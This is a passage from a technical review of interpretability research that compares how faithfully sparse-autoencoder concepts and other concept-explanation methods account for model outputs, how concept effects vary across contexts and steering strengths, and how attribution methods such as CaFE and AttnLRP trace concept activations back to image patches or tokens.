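The SAE has by far the lowest errors, but its rank correlation is only 0.366. It nearly always identifies the top class but is much less reliable about the order of the other hundred. An explanation based on it may help show why the model chose *piano*, but not why *chair* came second and *lamp* third. The low correlation may partly come from the label smoothing Kumar and Ahuja used to train the classifier. Label smoothing pushes the wrong classes towards equal probabilities, so small errors can easily change their order.

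Four methods have slightly larger logit errors than the fully random explanation. ICE and CRAFT still usually identify the top class, so these errors don't mean that the methods' concepts are no better than random. The errors are partly due to units, since ICE uses TCAV scores and CRAFT uses Sobol indices, neither of which is in logit units. SURF correctly shows that these scores don't add up to the output, but a method can fail SURF and still rank its concepts well.

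Kumar and Ahuja also blame class-specific dictionaries, because SURF requires the logits of all 101 classes for every image. Every method except ConceptSHAP and the SAE uses such dictionaries.

It is unclear how much the SAE's result depends on its importance scores. In the supplement, Kumar and Ahuja state that they set MCD's importances to the dot product of each direction with the class's weights. For the SAE, they describe the dictionary and the number of active concepts but not how they set the importances. If they used the same dot product, the surrogate computes the logit of the SAE's reconstruction, and its only error is the reconstruction error's contribution to the logit, e · w_c. In that case, the benchmark measures how well five active concepts reconstruct the activation and doesn't test a separate scoring method. Running SURF twice, once with these dot products and once with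 the scores under test, would show which part of an explanation causes its error.

The SAE also had the lowest logit and probability errors on two other classifiers, but its performance varied:

| Classifier | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| VGG11 | 0.47 | 0.567 | 62.4% | 0.504 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.35 | 0.226 | 72.0% | 0.770 |

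The logit errors are smaller for VGG11 and InceptionV3, but the surrogate's top class differs from the classifier's much more often. ICE agreed with VGG11 on 93.7% of predictions, and MCD agreed with InceptionV3 on 89.1%. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that these classifiers' probabilities are less clear-cut, so small logit errors have larger effects.

On a task with several yes-or-no attributes for each face, MCD was more faithful than the SAE, with 96.6% accuracy compared with 81.9%. On age estimation, the SAE's surrogate differed from the model by 3.67 years on average, which is large compared with the model's own error of 5.14 years. On Caltech-101, adding more concepts helped the SAE at first, but its errors then fluctuated.

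### Comparison with the usual SAE measures

Kumar and Ahuja argue that neither reconstruction error nor the substitution test gives an absolute measure of faithfulness, and that a KL divergence is useful mainly for comparing one SAE with another. They discuss two other measures from work on vision SAEs. One is a deletion test that masks concepts and records the classifier's accuracy. The other compares each concept's direction with the closest class weights, but doesn't show how large the errors in the output would be.

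SURF's probability error is easier to interpret because it has a fixed range, but its logit error still needs a reference point. For Caltech-101, that reference point is the error of the fully random explanation, and the SAE's error is about a third as large. More importantly, SURF includes the importance scores, which the substitution test leaves out.

### Why SURF stops at the final layer

SURF gives each concept one fixed importance per class, which is enough only if a concept has the same effect per unit of activation on every input. This is true at the final linear layer but generally not at earlier layers. Kumar and Ahuja therefore leave intermediate layers to future work.

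In the earlier example, the logit equals ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1). If each concept is either absent (0) or present (1), the best linear fit is 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ − 0.25, which is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases. The explanation contains exactly the right concepts, but the test would still show an error because a linear surrogate cannot represent how they interact.

A surrogate would not test faithfulness if it used new integrated gradients contributions calculated for every input. Because integrated gradients guarantees completeness, adding these contributions to the baseline logit would reproduce every output exactly, even if the method had divided the credit badly.

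A useful extension would have to predict results that the scores don't already cover. For example, it could use the contributions from one image to predict the logit after removing a random group of concepts. That would test whether the scores describe the model's behaviour, but it would rely on deletion and so have the same problems. Predicting the logits for other real images would avoid unrealistic activations, but the images would usually differ in many concepts at once.

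Intermediate layers also have a separate activation at each image position. Kumar and colleagues addressed this part of the problem in the earlier version, using a classifier without the final step that averages over positions:

ŷ_c = Σ_j Σ_k α_{c,k} s_{c,k,j} (h_j · v_{c,k}) + b_c

Here h_j is the activation at position j, v_{c,k} is the concept's direction, and the weight s_{c,k,j} measures how much the class relies on finding concept k at that position. For each concept, the weights add up to 1 across positions. Including these weights made every earlier method tested more faithful, but the surrogate is still linear, so it cannot represent interactions between concepts.

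### Errors that each test can detect

The toy example can show which faults deletion and SURF detect at the final layer. With the correct scores, the deletion area is 1.925 and SURF's logit error for the class is 0.1, which comes from the reconstruction error. The table introduces one fault at a time.

| Fault | Deletion curve | SURF's logit error |
|---|---|---|
| Every score is twice as large as it should be | Unchanged | Rises to 4.2 |
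| The contributions 2.0 and 2.1 are the wrong way round | Area rises to 1.975 | Still 0.1 on this input |
| The dictionary misses evidence for the class with weights (1, −4, 3) | Starts at 7 and levels off at 5 | 5.0 |
| Another dictionary gives the same reconstruction but divides it differently | Area is 1.45, with a correct ranking | Still 0.1 |

SURF cannot detect the swapped contributions on this image because their sum is the same, but it would detect them on an image with different activations. If only concept 1 were active, for example, its wrong importance would change the predicted logit. SURF therefore needs varied test images, while a deletion test can detect the wrong order from this image alone.

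The deletion curve shows the missing evidence only if the test keeps the reconstruction error. If the test leaves the error out, the curve starts at 2 and ends at 0, and the ranking looks complete.

Neither test detects the last fault, which only a comparison between dictionaries can reveal.

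## Why the same concept changes the logits differently in different contexts

Setting a concept to zero always moves the layer's activation along the concept's direction, but later nonlinear layers can turn that movement into different logit changes in different contexts. A concept's contribution measured on one input may therefore be different on another.

Suppose a language model has a concept for copying an earlier word. The model's logit for "apple" is ReLU(u_copy + u_apple − 1) and its logit for "car" is ReLU(u_copy + u_car − 1), where each activation is 0 or 1. If the prompt contains "apple", removing the copying concept lowers only the "apple" logit, by 1. If the prompt contains "car" instead, removing the concept lowers only the "car" logit, also by 1. The concept has the same function in both prompts, but the two logit changes, (−1, 0) and (0, −1), are perpendicular.

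### Input concepts and output concepts

Researchers usually name a concept after the text that activates it most. They may then use it for steering, which means raising its activation to push the model's output towards that name. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that this often fails because a concept that detects a topic need not promote words about it. They give each concept two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for its direction:

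input score = share of the concept's top activating tokens that are among the 20

output score = P(steered) − P(original), where P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

Here p is the probability of the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, r is its rank and |V| is the vocabulary size. The rank term is close to 1 for any well-ranked token, so the output score mostly measures a rise in probability. To compute the score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the concept's activation by ten times the largest concept activation.

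Arad and colleagues scored 100 random concepts from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero. In the last third, output scores tended to be high and input scores near zero. Concepts in the layers between scored low on both.

A layer-8 concept that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 concept for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a moderate strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. A few concepts score high on both, but they too tend to promote words that follow the detected word. For example, steering with a concept for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

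Keeping only concepts with high output scores raised the average number of concept-related tokens per text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Some of this gain is expected, because the count uses the same 20 tokens as the output score. The steering benchmark AxBench is a more independent test. A language model rates whether each text contains the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and these ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 2.

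| Method, on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench published it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report is relative to the published scores. Relative to the scores from their own rerun, selection improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The averages after selection also leave out every concept that failed the threshold, while the published averages cover the whole benchmark.

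### Describing a concept by what it does

If activating text is a poor guide to a concept's effect, the description could come from the effect instead. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared three sources of evidence that a language model can turn into a description:

- **MaxAct:** the text that activates the concept most.
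- **VocabProj:** the tokens that the concept's direction most promotes or suppresses according to the logit lens.
- **TokenChange:** the tokens whose logits change most when researchers amplify the concept on random prompts.

They tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the concept and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the concept's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they generated text while amplifying the concept, and again while amplifying each of two random concepts. A judge model then picked the text that best matched the description, so guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

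For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, MaxAct descriptions passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 54.9% for TokenChange and 56.5% for VocabProj. MaxAct did better on the input test. Combining the sources gave the best results on both tests, which suggests that they capture different information.

One concept is active mainly on text about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these facts suggest that the concept represents expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which would not be clear from either fact alone.

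Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 concepts where each description had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they described complementary aspects of the concept, and in another 23% the VocabProj description was a more general version of the MaxAct one. In the remaining 13% they had no clear relation, so two descriptions of the same concept can both pass without being clearly related.

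Output-based descriptions can also help when a concept has no known activating text. Prompts written from these descriptions activated 62% of the tested residual-stream concepts that a public database listed as "dead", meaning never active. The figure was 9.1% for SAEs on the model's feed-forward layers.

A description of the effect may still hold only for one steering strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) examines concepts whose activating text suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". As the steering strength changed, the output switched to a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. The paper recommends testing a range of strengths, groups of concepts as well as single ones, and random directions that disturb the activation by the same amount. In all three models tested, steering with concept directions damaged performance on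 unrelated tasks at a level of disturbance where random directions did not.

### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

Hoang and colleagues developed Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA) to measure how much a concept's effect varies. They ablate one concept in up to 64 contexts where it is active and record the change in every logit each time. They then scale each list of changes to length 1, giving a direction v_i for context i, and compute the directional agreement:

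C = [1 / n(n − 1)] Σ_{i≠k} v_i · v_k

This is the average cosine similarity between the effects in two different contexts. It is 1 if the logits always change in the same direction and 0 for the two copying prompts above.

C can be low for several reasons. For example, if the changes are (1, 0) in two contexts and (−1, 0) in two others, C is −1/3, even though all four changes lie on one line. FEGA therefore checks for five patterns in a fixed order and keeps the first that fits. In the table, the fraction that a dimension "explains" is its share of the summed squared lengths of the directions.

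| Pattern | What the logit changes look like | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction | The same direction in nearly every context | C of at least 0.80 |
| Axis | One line, pointing both ways | One dimension explains 80%, with at least 15% of contexts on each side |
| Several directions | Two to four groups, each with its own direction | Agreement of at least 0.70 within each group, and 0.10 higher on average than for all contexts together |
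| Low-dimensional span | All changes lie in a small subspace | 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions explain 90% |
| Low-dimensional variation | A common average direction, with deviations in a small subspace | Deviations make up at least 10% of the total, and 2–4 dimensions explain 80% of them |

If none of these fits, FEGA checks for a partial match, such as a weaker low-dimensional pattern. It labels effects "unresolved" if they spread over many dimensions, and "undefined" if they don't meet the conditions for "unresolved" either. It doesn't classify concepts with fewer than eight usable contexts. Because scaling hides the size of each effect, a separate flag marks concepts whose effect sizes vary by more than their average.

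### Concepts for facts and concepts for operations

Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to three SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of different sizes. Each SAE has about 65,000 concepts.

The researchers expected the results to depend on a concept's role. A "value-like" concept concerns fixed information. A concept for Paris, for example, means much the same whether the prompt asks for the capital of France or compares tourist destinations. A "pointer-like" concept supports an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

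To find value-like concepts, they trained a mask to select those that change the country the model gives for a city while leaving facts such as its language and continent alone. For pointer-like concepts, they used four tasks:

- copying a word that followed an earlier pattern
- applying a labelling rule given in the prompt
- completing a rule about invented categories
- translating a word, which also requires stored vocabulary

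They selected concepts that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples, with a similar requirement within individual groups of prompts.

A concept can be active throughout a task without affecting the answer. Removing each selected set of concepts at the final token tests whether the set has an effect. In the labelling task, a prompt might establish that "produce" and "smell" together mean "find". Removing the nine selected TopK concepts cut accuracy on this task from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing random sets of nine concepts with similar activation frequency and strength left accuracy at 93.6% on average. Across all combinations of task and SAE, removing the selected set lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than removing the random sets did.

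The table shows the share of concepts in each FEGA class, leaving out those with too little evidence to classify. The last column combines all four tasks and all three SAEs, and counts a concept once for each task it was selected for.

| Class | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka | Pointer-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Axis | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
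| Several directions | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Low-dimensional span | 10.3% | 21.9% | 20.7% | 1.3% |
| Low-dimensional variation | 3.6% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 0% |
| One-dimensional but diffuse | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Unresolved | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |
| Number classified | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 classified value-like concepts changed the logits in a single direction. Removing a concept for France might raise the logit of another country in one prompt and shift the model towards another language in a different prompt. A concept can be important without a stable direction. Removing the nine TopK concepts from the labelling task destroyed most of the model's accuracy, yet none had a single direction. Five were undefined, three were unresolved and one had a low-dimensional span.

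Value-like concepts had low-dimensional effects far more often than pointer-like ones, as Hoang and colleagues expected. However, they selected the two groups in very different ways, which may account for some of the contrast. A concept that is active on 90% of a task's prompts could have varied effects simply because it is active in so many contexts. "Undefined" is the largest class in every column, and it means that FEGA found no pattern, which doesn't show that there is none. The results come from one layer of one model.

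FEGA also compares changes across the whole vocabulary. If removing a concept changes three logits by (−1, 2, 0) in one context and (−1, 0, 2) in another, the directional agreement is 0.2, even though the first logit falls by 1 both times. Low agreement therefore rules out a single steering direction, but the concept's contribution to a particular logit may still be stable.

### Why activation patterns don't reveal effects

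Researchers often look for the concepts behind a behaviour by checking which are active when it occurs. Guo and colleagues prove that such data generally cannot determine what an intervention will do. Suppose a model's activation (x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) on one prompt and (3, 0) on another, and the logits are 1 and 3. Both x₁ and x₁ + 5x₂ fit these data, so either could be the formula for the logit. Raising x₂ by 1 would change the logit by 0 under the first formula and by 5 under the second. More prompts would distinguish the formulas only if x₂ were nonzero on at least one of them.

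Access to the model solves this problem because the gradient measures how the logit responds in any direction. Guo and colleagues compared it with the slope of a straight line fitted to each concept's score and the model's output across prompts. For the concepts their statistical method had selected, the effect computed from the gradient was typically only 3–5% as large as the fitted slope. They trace such gaps to three sources:

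- **Curvature:** the slope fitted across prompts differs from the average slope at each prompt.
- **Other changes:** in ordinary text, other parts of the activation vary along with the concept, while an intervention changes the concept alone.
- **Varying sensitivity:** the concept's activation and the model's sensitivity to it rise and fall together.

Variation in a logit's sensitivity to a concept doesn't affect steering by a fixed amount, but it matters for ablation and for any average contribution. Suppose a concept has an activation of 4 on one prompt, where each unit adds 0.5 to the logit. On another prompt its activation is 0, and each unit would subtract 0.5. Its contributions are 2 and 0, which average 1, but multiplying the average activation, 2, by the average slope, 0, gives 0. We therefore need to compute the contribution for each input before averaging, unless the readout is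 linear and the slope never changes.

The difference also affects which concepts researchers choose. Guo and colleagues selected up to ten concepts per task by their gradient-based effects and ablated them on new prompts. In every combination of model and task, ablating these concepts had a larger average effect than ablating concepts chosen by correlation, rank tests or fitted slopes. In three of four models, gradient selection also did better on average than the more elaborate method that selected the concepts above.

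### Concepts shared by a model's reasoning and its answer

The same problem arises when researchers use concepts to check a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the concepts active when a model answers directly with those active when it reasons first. They used five models and four question sets, and kept only questions that the model answered the same way in both cases. To measure whether the shared concepts matter, they removed those concepts from the direct run and recorded Δp, the fall in the answer's probability.

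Overlap between the two runs was generally high but was a poor predictor of Δp. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with about 50% of all cases.

Removing the shared concepts still had a much larger effect than removing the same number of random concepts that were active in only one of the runs. A control matched for the total size of the change also had almost no effect. Removing the same number of the most active concepts lowered the probability slightly more than removing the shared ones, so activation strength identifies the important concepts about as well as overlap does.

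The effect also depended on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers, though it varied less in the Qwen3 models. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting either the average over layers or the layer with the highest value.

For one question about Chinese folk art, some of the important shared concepts were about things the model's reasoning never mentioned, such as Chinese names in Latin letters and exam-style text. A high Δp shows that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after reasoning, but not that the written reasoning describes those concepts or that writing it caused the answer.

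### Interpretability and usefulness for steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test whether SAEs with more readable concepts steer better. The researchers covered five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, and measured interpretability with automated ratings and steering with AxBench's score.

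The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering performance was 0.298, so in a random pair of these SAEs, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and close to zero or negative for those with more than 500 active concepts.

Wang and colleagues then selected concepts by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. They define confidence from the k most probable tokens:

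C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

A lower C_k means the model concentrates more probability on these tokens. The selection favours concepts with a large change in either direction, regardless of which tokens become more likely.

| Concepts used for steering | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
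| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

These averages are 13–41% higher than with the output score, although the paper's headline figure is 52.5%. Part of the gain may come from trying several subsets of concepts for each SAE and keeping the one that steers best.

Wang and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage improvement in steering from selection, and conclude that interpretability and steering are no longer linked after selection. However, the more interpretable SAEs could still have better final steering scores, because an SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement. The weak correlation before selection is more direct evidence that interpretability scores are a poor substitute for testing interventions.

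### What a dataset-wide average hides

In the copying example, the average logit change over the two prompts is (−0.5, −0.5). This suggests that the concept slightly supports both words, which is not what happens in either prompt. Averages can be just as misleading for a single logit. The three concepts below all have an average contribution of 0.5 over ten inputs:

| Concept | Contributions on ten inputs | Average |
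|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 on every input | 0.5 |
| B | 5 on one input, 0 on nine | 0.5 |
| C | 2.5 on six inputs, −2.5 on four | 0.5 |

Concept A has a small, steady effect. Concept B usually has no effect, but it may determine the answer when it is active. Concept C lowers the logit almost as often as it raises it. Averaging the absolute values of C's effects would show that they are large, but not whether they raise or lower the logit.

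A report on a concept should therefore include how often the concept is active and, separately, its average effect on the inputs where it is active. It should also include the spread of the concept's contributions to the logit being studied and the share that are negative. If the correct token varies between prompts, as in copying, researchers can measure the effect on whichever token is correct in each prompt. Removing the copying concept lowers that token's logit by 1 in both prompts, a consistent effect that is hidden when researchers average over fixed tokens.

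The contexts used to measure a concept's effect should differ from those used to choose the concept. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the estimated effect with an interval from held-out prompts. For steering, the strength and the effects on unrelated outputs also matter. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) treats stability across contexts and spread to other outputs as separate side effects, and tries to predict both before steering.

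Retraining the SAE adds another source of variation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a test for image encoders that compares concepts' effects instead of their directions. It ablates a concept in one SAE and the matching concept in another, then divides the squared distance between the two output changes by the squared size of the first change. The match passes if this ratio is at most 0.25, so a second change in the same direction but half as large as the first only just passes.

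## Finding the parts of an input that activate a concept

Knowing how a concept affects the logits doesn't explain what made it active. Most displays of a concept show inputs or positions where it is active and leave the reader to infer the cause. Input attribution instead starts from the activation and traces it back to pixels or tokens. Each approach relies on an assumption:

| Display | What it shows | What it assumes |
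|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | The inputs where the concept is most active | The concept responds to whatever these inputs share |
| Crops | A small area around the most active position | The cause is near that position |
| Activation maps and highlighted tokens | The concept's activation at every position | The cause is where the concept is active |
| Input attribution | A score for each pixel, patch or token | The method divides up the activation correctly |

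### Top-activating examples

To find top examples, researchers run the model on a large dataset, record each concept's highest activation on each input and display the inputs with the highest values. *D-Scope* (2026), which studies image generators, also crops each image around the most active position and treats the crops as the concept's visual evidence.

The top images for a concept usually have several things in common, so it can be hard to tell which one the concept represents. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two concepts with nearly identical top images and active regions, although one represents whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is. The top images for another concept show birds with pale tail feathers, but the concept could also represent the tail's pose, its prominence or whether the bird is flying.

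Language has the same problem. Gao and colleagues cite a concept that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" scores well because it covers every case where the concept is active, but it also covers many where the concept is inactive. Random text rarely contains "stop", so testing the description on random inactive examples is unlikely to expose the mistake. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as dictionaries grow and concepts become more specific.

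### Sampling weaker and inactive examples

Top examples also show only a concept's strongest activations. A concept that is strongest on close-ups of wheels might be active at half strength on plates and clocks, which would suggest that it represents round objects. To include such cases, Delisle and Tan give the language model that writes their descriptions up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the concept's nonzero activations.

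Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, divide a concept's activations into 20 bins by strength and sample 100. Most activations are weak, so simple random sampling would miss the strong ones. So they weight each activation by 1/n^0.9, where n is the number of activations in its bin. If one bin holds 10,000 weak activations and another holds 10 strong ones, the first draw has a 33% chance of picking a strong one, compared with 0.1% under simple random sampling.

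Inactive examples help even more directly, because they show which shared properties are not enough to activate the concept. Gu and colleagues measured this with 1,000 concepts and five pairs of new images per concept. The images in each pair were similar overall but activated the concept to very different degrees. A language model was given some evidence about the concept and predicted which image activated it more, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows its accuracy for concepts from DINOv3, an image model, on two datasets of birds, one of cars and one of general photographs.

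| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description of the top examples | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top examples with activation maps | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top examples and low-activation examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |

Adding low-activation examples raised accuracy by 1.7 to 6.9 points across these datasets and a second image model. Also adding edited images raised it slightly further in seven of the eight cases. The test probably underestimates how misleading top examples can be, because Gu and colleagues excluded concepts with more than 20% of their activation on the background.

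The choice of inactive examples matters too. Delisle and Tan test each description on random inactive text and on text where the concept is inactive but another concept with a similar direction is active. For the "don't stop" concept, a useful inactive example would be "the bus stop".

### Activation maps and highlighted tokens

The DINOv2 model studied by Fel and colleagues divides an image into 256 patches, so each of its activation maps has only 256 values. Enlarging a map to the size of the photograph adds detail by interpolating between patches, which produces smooth shapes that may seem to follow an object's outline.

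Some tokens don't correspond to any part of the image. DINOv2 has a class token, which summarises the whole image, and four register tokens, which give the model extra space for global information. Fel and colleagues found hundreds of concepts that are active only on register tokens. These represent properties such as lighting, motion blur and lens effects. A map of their activations over the patches would be blank, even though something in the image activated them.

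Highlighted tokens are the equivalent display for text. They work best for concepts tied to particular words, which are common in some SAEs. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), 30–78% of the concepts studied, depending on the model, layer and dataset, got more than half of their total activation from their top 30 tokens. Highlighting is less helpful for broader concepts, which are often active at scattered positions in a passage, according to *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026). That paper instead trains an SAE on the average activation over a span of text, so its concepts describe the span but don't locate the evidence within it.

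### Why a concept can be active far from its cause

In a transformer, attention updates each position with a weighted mixture of information from other positions. In a toy version of the "Despair" example described earlier, the image has three patches: bare floor, spilled pills and a frowning face. The pills supply 4 units of evidence, the face 3 and the floor none. Each position sums the evidence using its own attention weights, and the concept's activation there is the amount, if any, by which the sum exceeds 2.

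| Position | Weight on floor | Weight on pills | Weight on face | Evidence received | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Pills | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Face | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The activation map is highest on the floor, even though the floor contributed nothing to the concept's activation, and it is blank on the pills, which contributed most. If the attention weights are held fixed, removing either the pills or the face stops the concept from activating anywhere.

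The "Elsewhere" concepts in DINOv2 are a real example of the same mismatch. Fel and colleagues display each one with two maps, one of where the concept is active and one of the parts of the image that, when masked, make it disappear. They point out that using a heatmap means tacitly assuming that a concept is only about the position where it is active.

### CaFE and the effective receptive field

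Han and colleagues developed Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE) to replace activation maps with input attribution. For concept k and image I, they define the effective receptive field as

ERF_k(I) = {(p, A(p | z_k, I)) : p ∈ I}

where p is an image patch, z_k is the concept's activation and A is the score that an attribution method gives the patch. To compute it, they choose a position where the concept is active, usually the most active one. They then trace that activation back through the SAE's encoder and the image model to the patches. The formula doesn't specify how to calculate A, so the result depends on the attribution method.

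They tested CaFE on CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of the CLIP image model. At each layer they trained a Matryoshka SAE on 500 million patches from ImageNet. Besides "Despair", they describe a "roaring face" concept that seems to respond to an open mouth but also depends on eyes and a nose.

To check the maps, they used a patch insertion test:

1. Rank the patches by attribution score or, for comparison, by the concept's activation at each patch.
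2. Start with a blank image and add the original patches in that order.
3. Record the concept's activation after each step.
4. Calculate the area under the curve. A larger area means that the first patches restored more of the activation.

In the toy example, the activation on the floor comes from the pills (2.0) and the face (0.9). Adding patches in that order restores the activation after two steps. Ranking by activation puts the floor first, then the face, then the pills, so the activation returns only at the third step. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area is 0.45 for the first order and 0.15 for the second.

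In the real tests, ranking by attribution restored the activation much faster than ranking by activation, though the improvement was modest for concepts that were active on their own evidence. Han and colleagues found that AttnLRP, an attribution method designed for transformers, did better than integrated gradients, KernelSHAP and the plain gradient.

The insertion test shows whether the top-ranked patches are enough to activate the concept, but not whether other evidence in the original image would also be enough. It also relies on mostly blank images, which the model rarely encounters, so it shares a weakness with deletion tests.

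### How common non-local concepts are

Han and colleagues call a concept non-local if its most active patches don't match its effective receptive field. They inspected the first 100 concepts at each layer by hand. The few non-local concepts before layer 9 were all active only on the class token. The share of non-local concepts rose sharply in later layers and peaked at about 14% at layer 22. Many of them were abstract, such as "three" and "knight in armour".

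This suggests that activation maps are adequate for most concepts in this model, but that exceptions are common enough to require a check. Even if every label were correct, finding 14 non-local concepts in a random sample of 100 would be consistent with a true share of roughly 8–22%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are subjective, and the count also assumes that the attribution maps are correct.

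### The 2026 extension

In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, the same group (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) extended CaFE as part of a broader framework. They renamed the method Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation (CAFE) and call its maps instance-specific effective receptive fields, but the formula is the same. In the 2025 paper, the group claimed that the maps identify causes, but they now call them "attributional evidence" and don't claim formal causal identification.

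One of the new examples is the "three" concept at layer 22. Its most active patches seem arbitrary, but attribution highlights three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Another concept is active on the class token, so it has no activation map, but attribution traces it to green areas throughout the image.

In this version of the insertion test, attribution generally beat the activation ranking across layers. AttnLRP again did best, with integrated gradients close behind.

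Gu and colleagues also trace class-token concepts back to patches, but they use the plain gradient. They keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for at least 80% of the gradient's total size. The gradient measures how sensitive the concept is to each patch rather than how much the patch contributed, so a gradient map can differ from a contribution map.

### Why attribution methods give different maps

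Integrated gradients works for pixels in the same way as for concepts. The path runs from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image, and the pixel scores add up to the difference in the concept's activation between the two images. A pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline, the pixels of pure black fur score zero even for a concept for black cats.

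AttnLRP adapts an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It passes the concept's activation backwards through the model as "relevance". At each layer, it divides each unit's relevance among its inputs according to how much each contributed. It has special rules for attention, where the model multiplies values that both depend on the image, and it splits the relevance of such a product equally between the two factors. It uses only the activations from the real image, so it doesn't need a baseline.

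A simplified attention step shows how the results can differ. The query q comes from the floor patch, and the key k and value v come from the pills patch. Without the usual softmax, the attention weight is q × k and the output is q × k × v. If the floor has strength f and the pills have strength s, then q = f and k = v = s, so the output is fs². When both strengths are 1, the output is 1.

| Method | Floor | Pills | Total |
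|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Equal split at each product | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The equal split gives half the output to v and half to the attention weight, and divides the weight's half between q and k. Integrated gradients gives each of the three factors a third. Both methods account for the whole activation, so we can't use completeness to decide which division is right. Both also give the floor some credit, because its query determines how much information it takes from the pills.

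AttnLRP gives a score to each number in a patch's vector, so researchers also have to combine the scores within each patch. When Kim and colleagues need a single score, they take the length of the vector of scores. They use two patches, with scores (1, −1) and (0.4, 0.4), to show that the method can change the ranking. Adding the scores ranks the second patch higher, 0.8 to 0, but adding their absolute values ranks the first higher, 2 to 0.8, as does taking the length, 1.41 to 0.57. Because lengths are never negative, a patch that suppresses the concept can look like evidence for it, and the map no longer adds up to the activation.

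### Maps that match an object's outline

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with a hand-drawn outline of the object. In *SPARC*, Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) trained an SAE with concepts shared between DINO, CLIP's image model and CLIP's text model, so they can trace a concept back to both patches in a photograph and words in its caption. The maps for a concept that responds to cats highlight the cat in the photograph and the word "cat" in the caption.

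To measure this on the COCO dataset, they added up the activations of all the concepts associated with an object and traced the total back to the image to produce a map. The score is the area where the map and the object's outline overlap, divided by the total area they cover. It was 0.137 for DINO and 0.131 for CLIP, compared with 0.157 for maps based on CLIP's ordinary image–text similarity and 0.305 for a specialised object detector.

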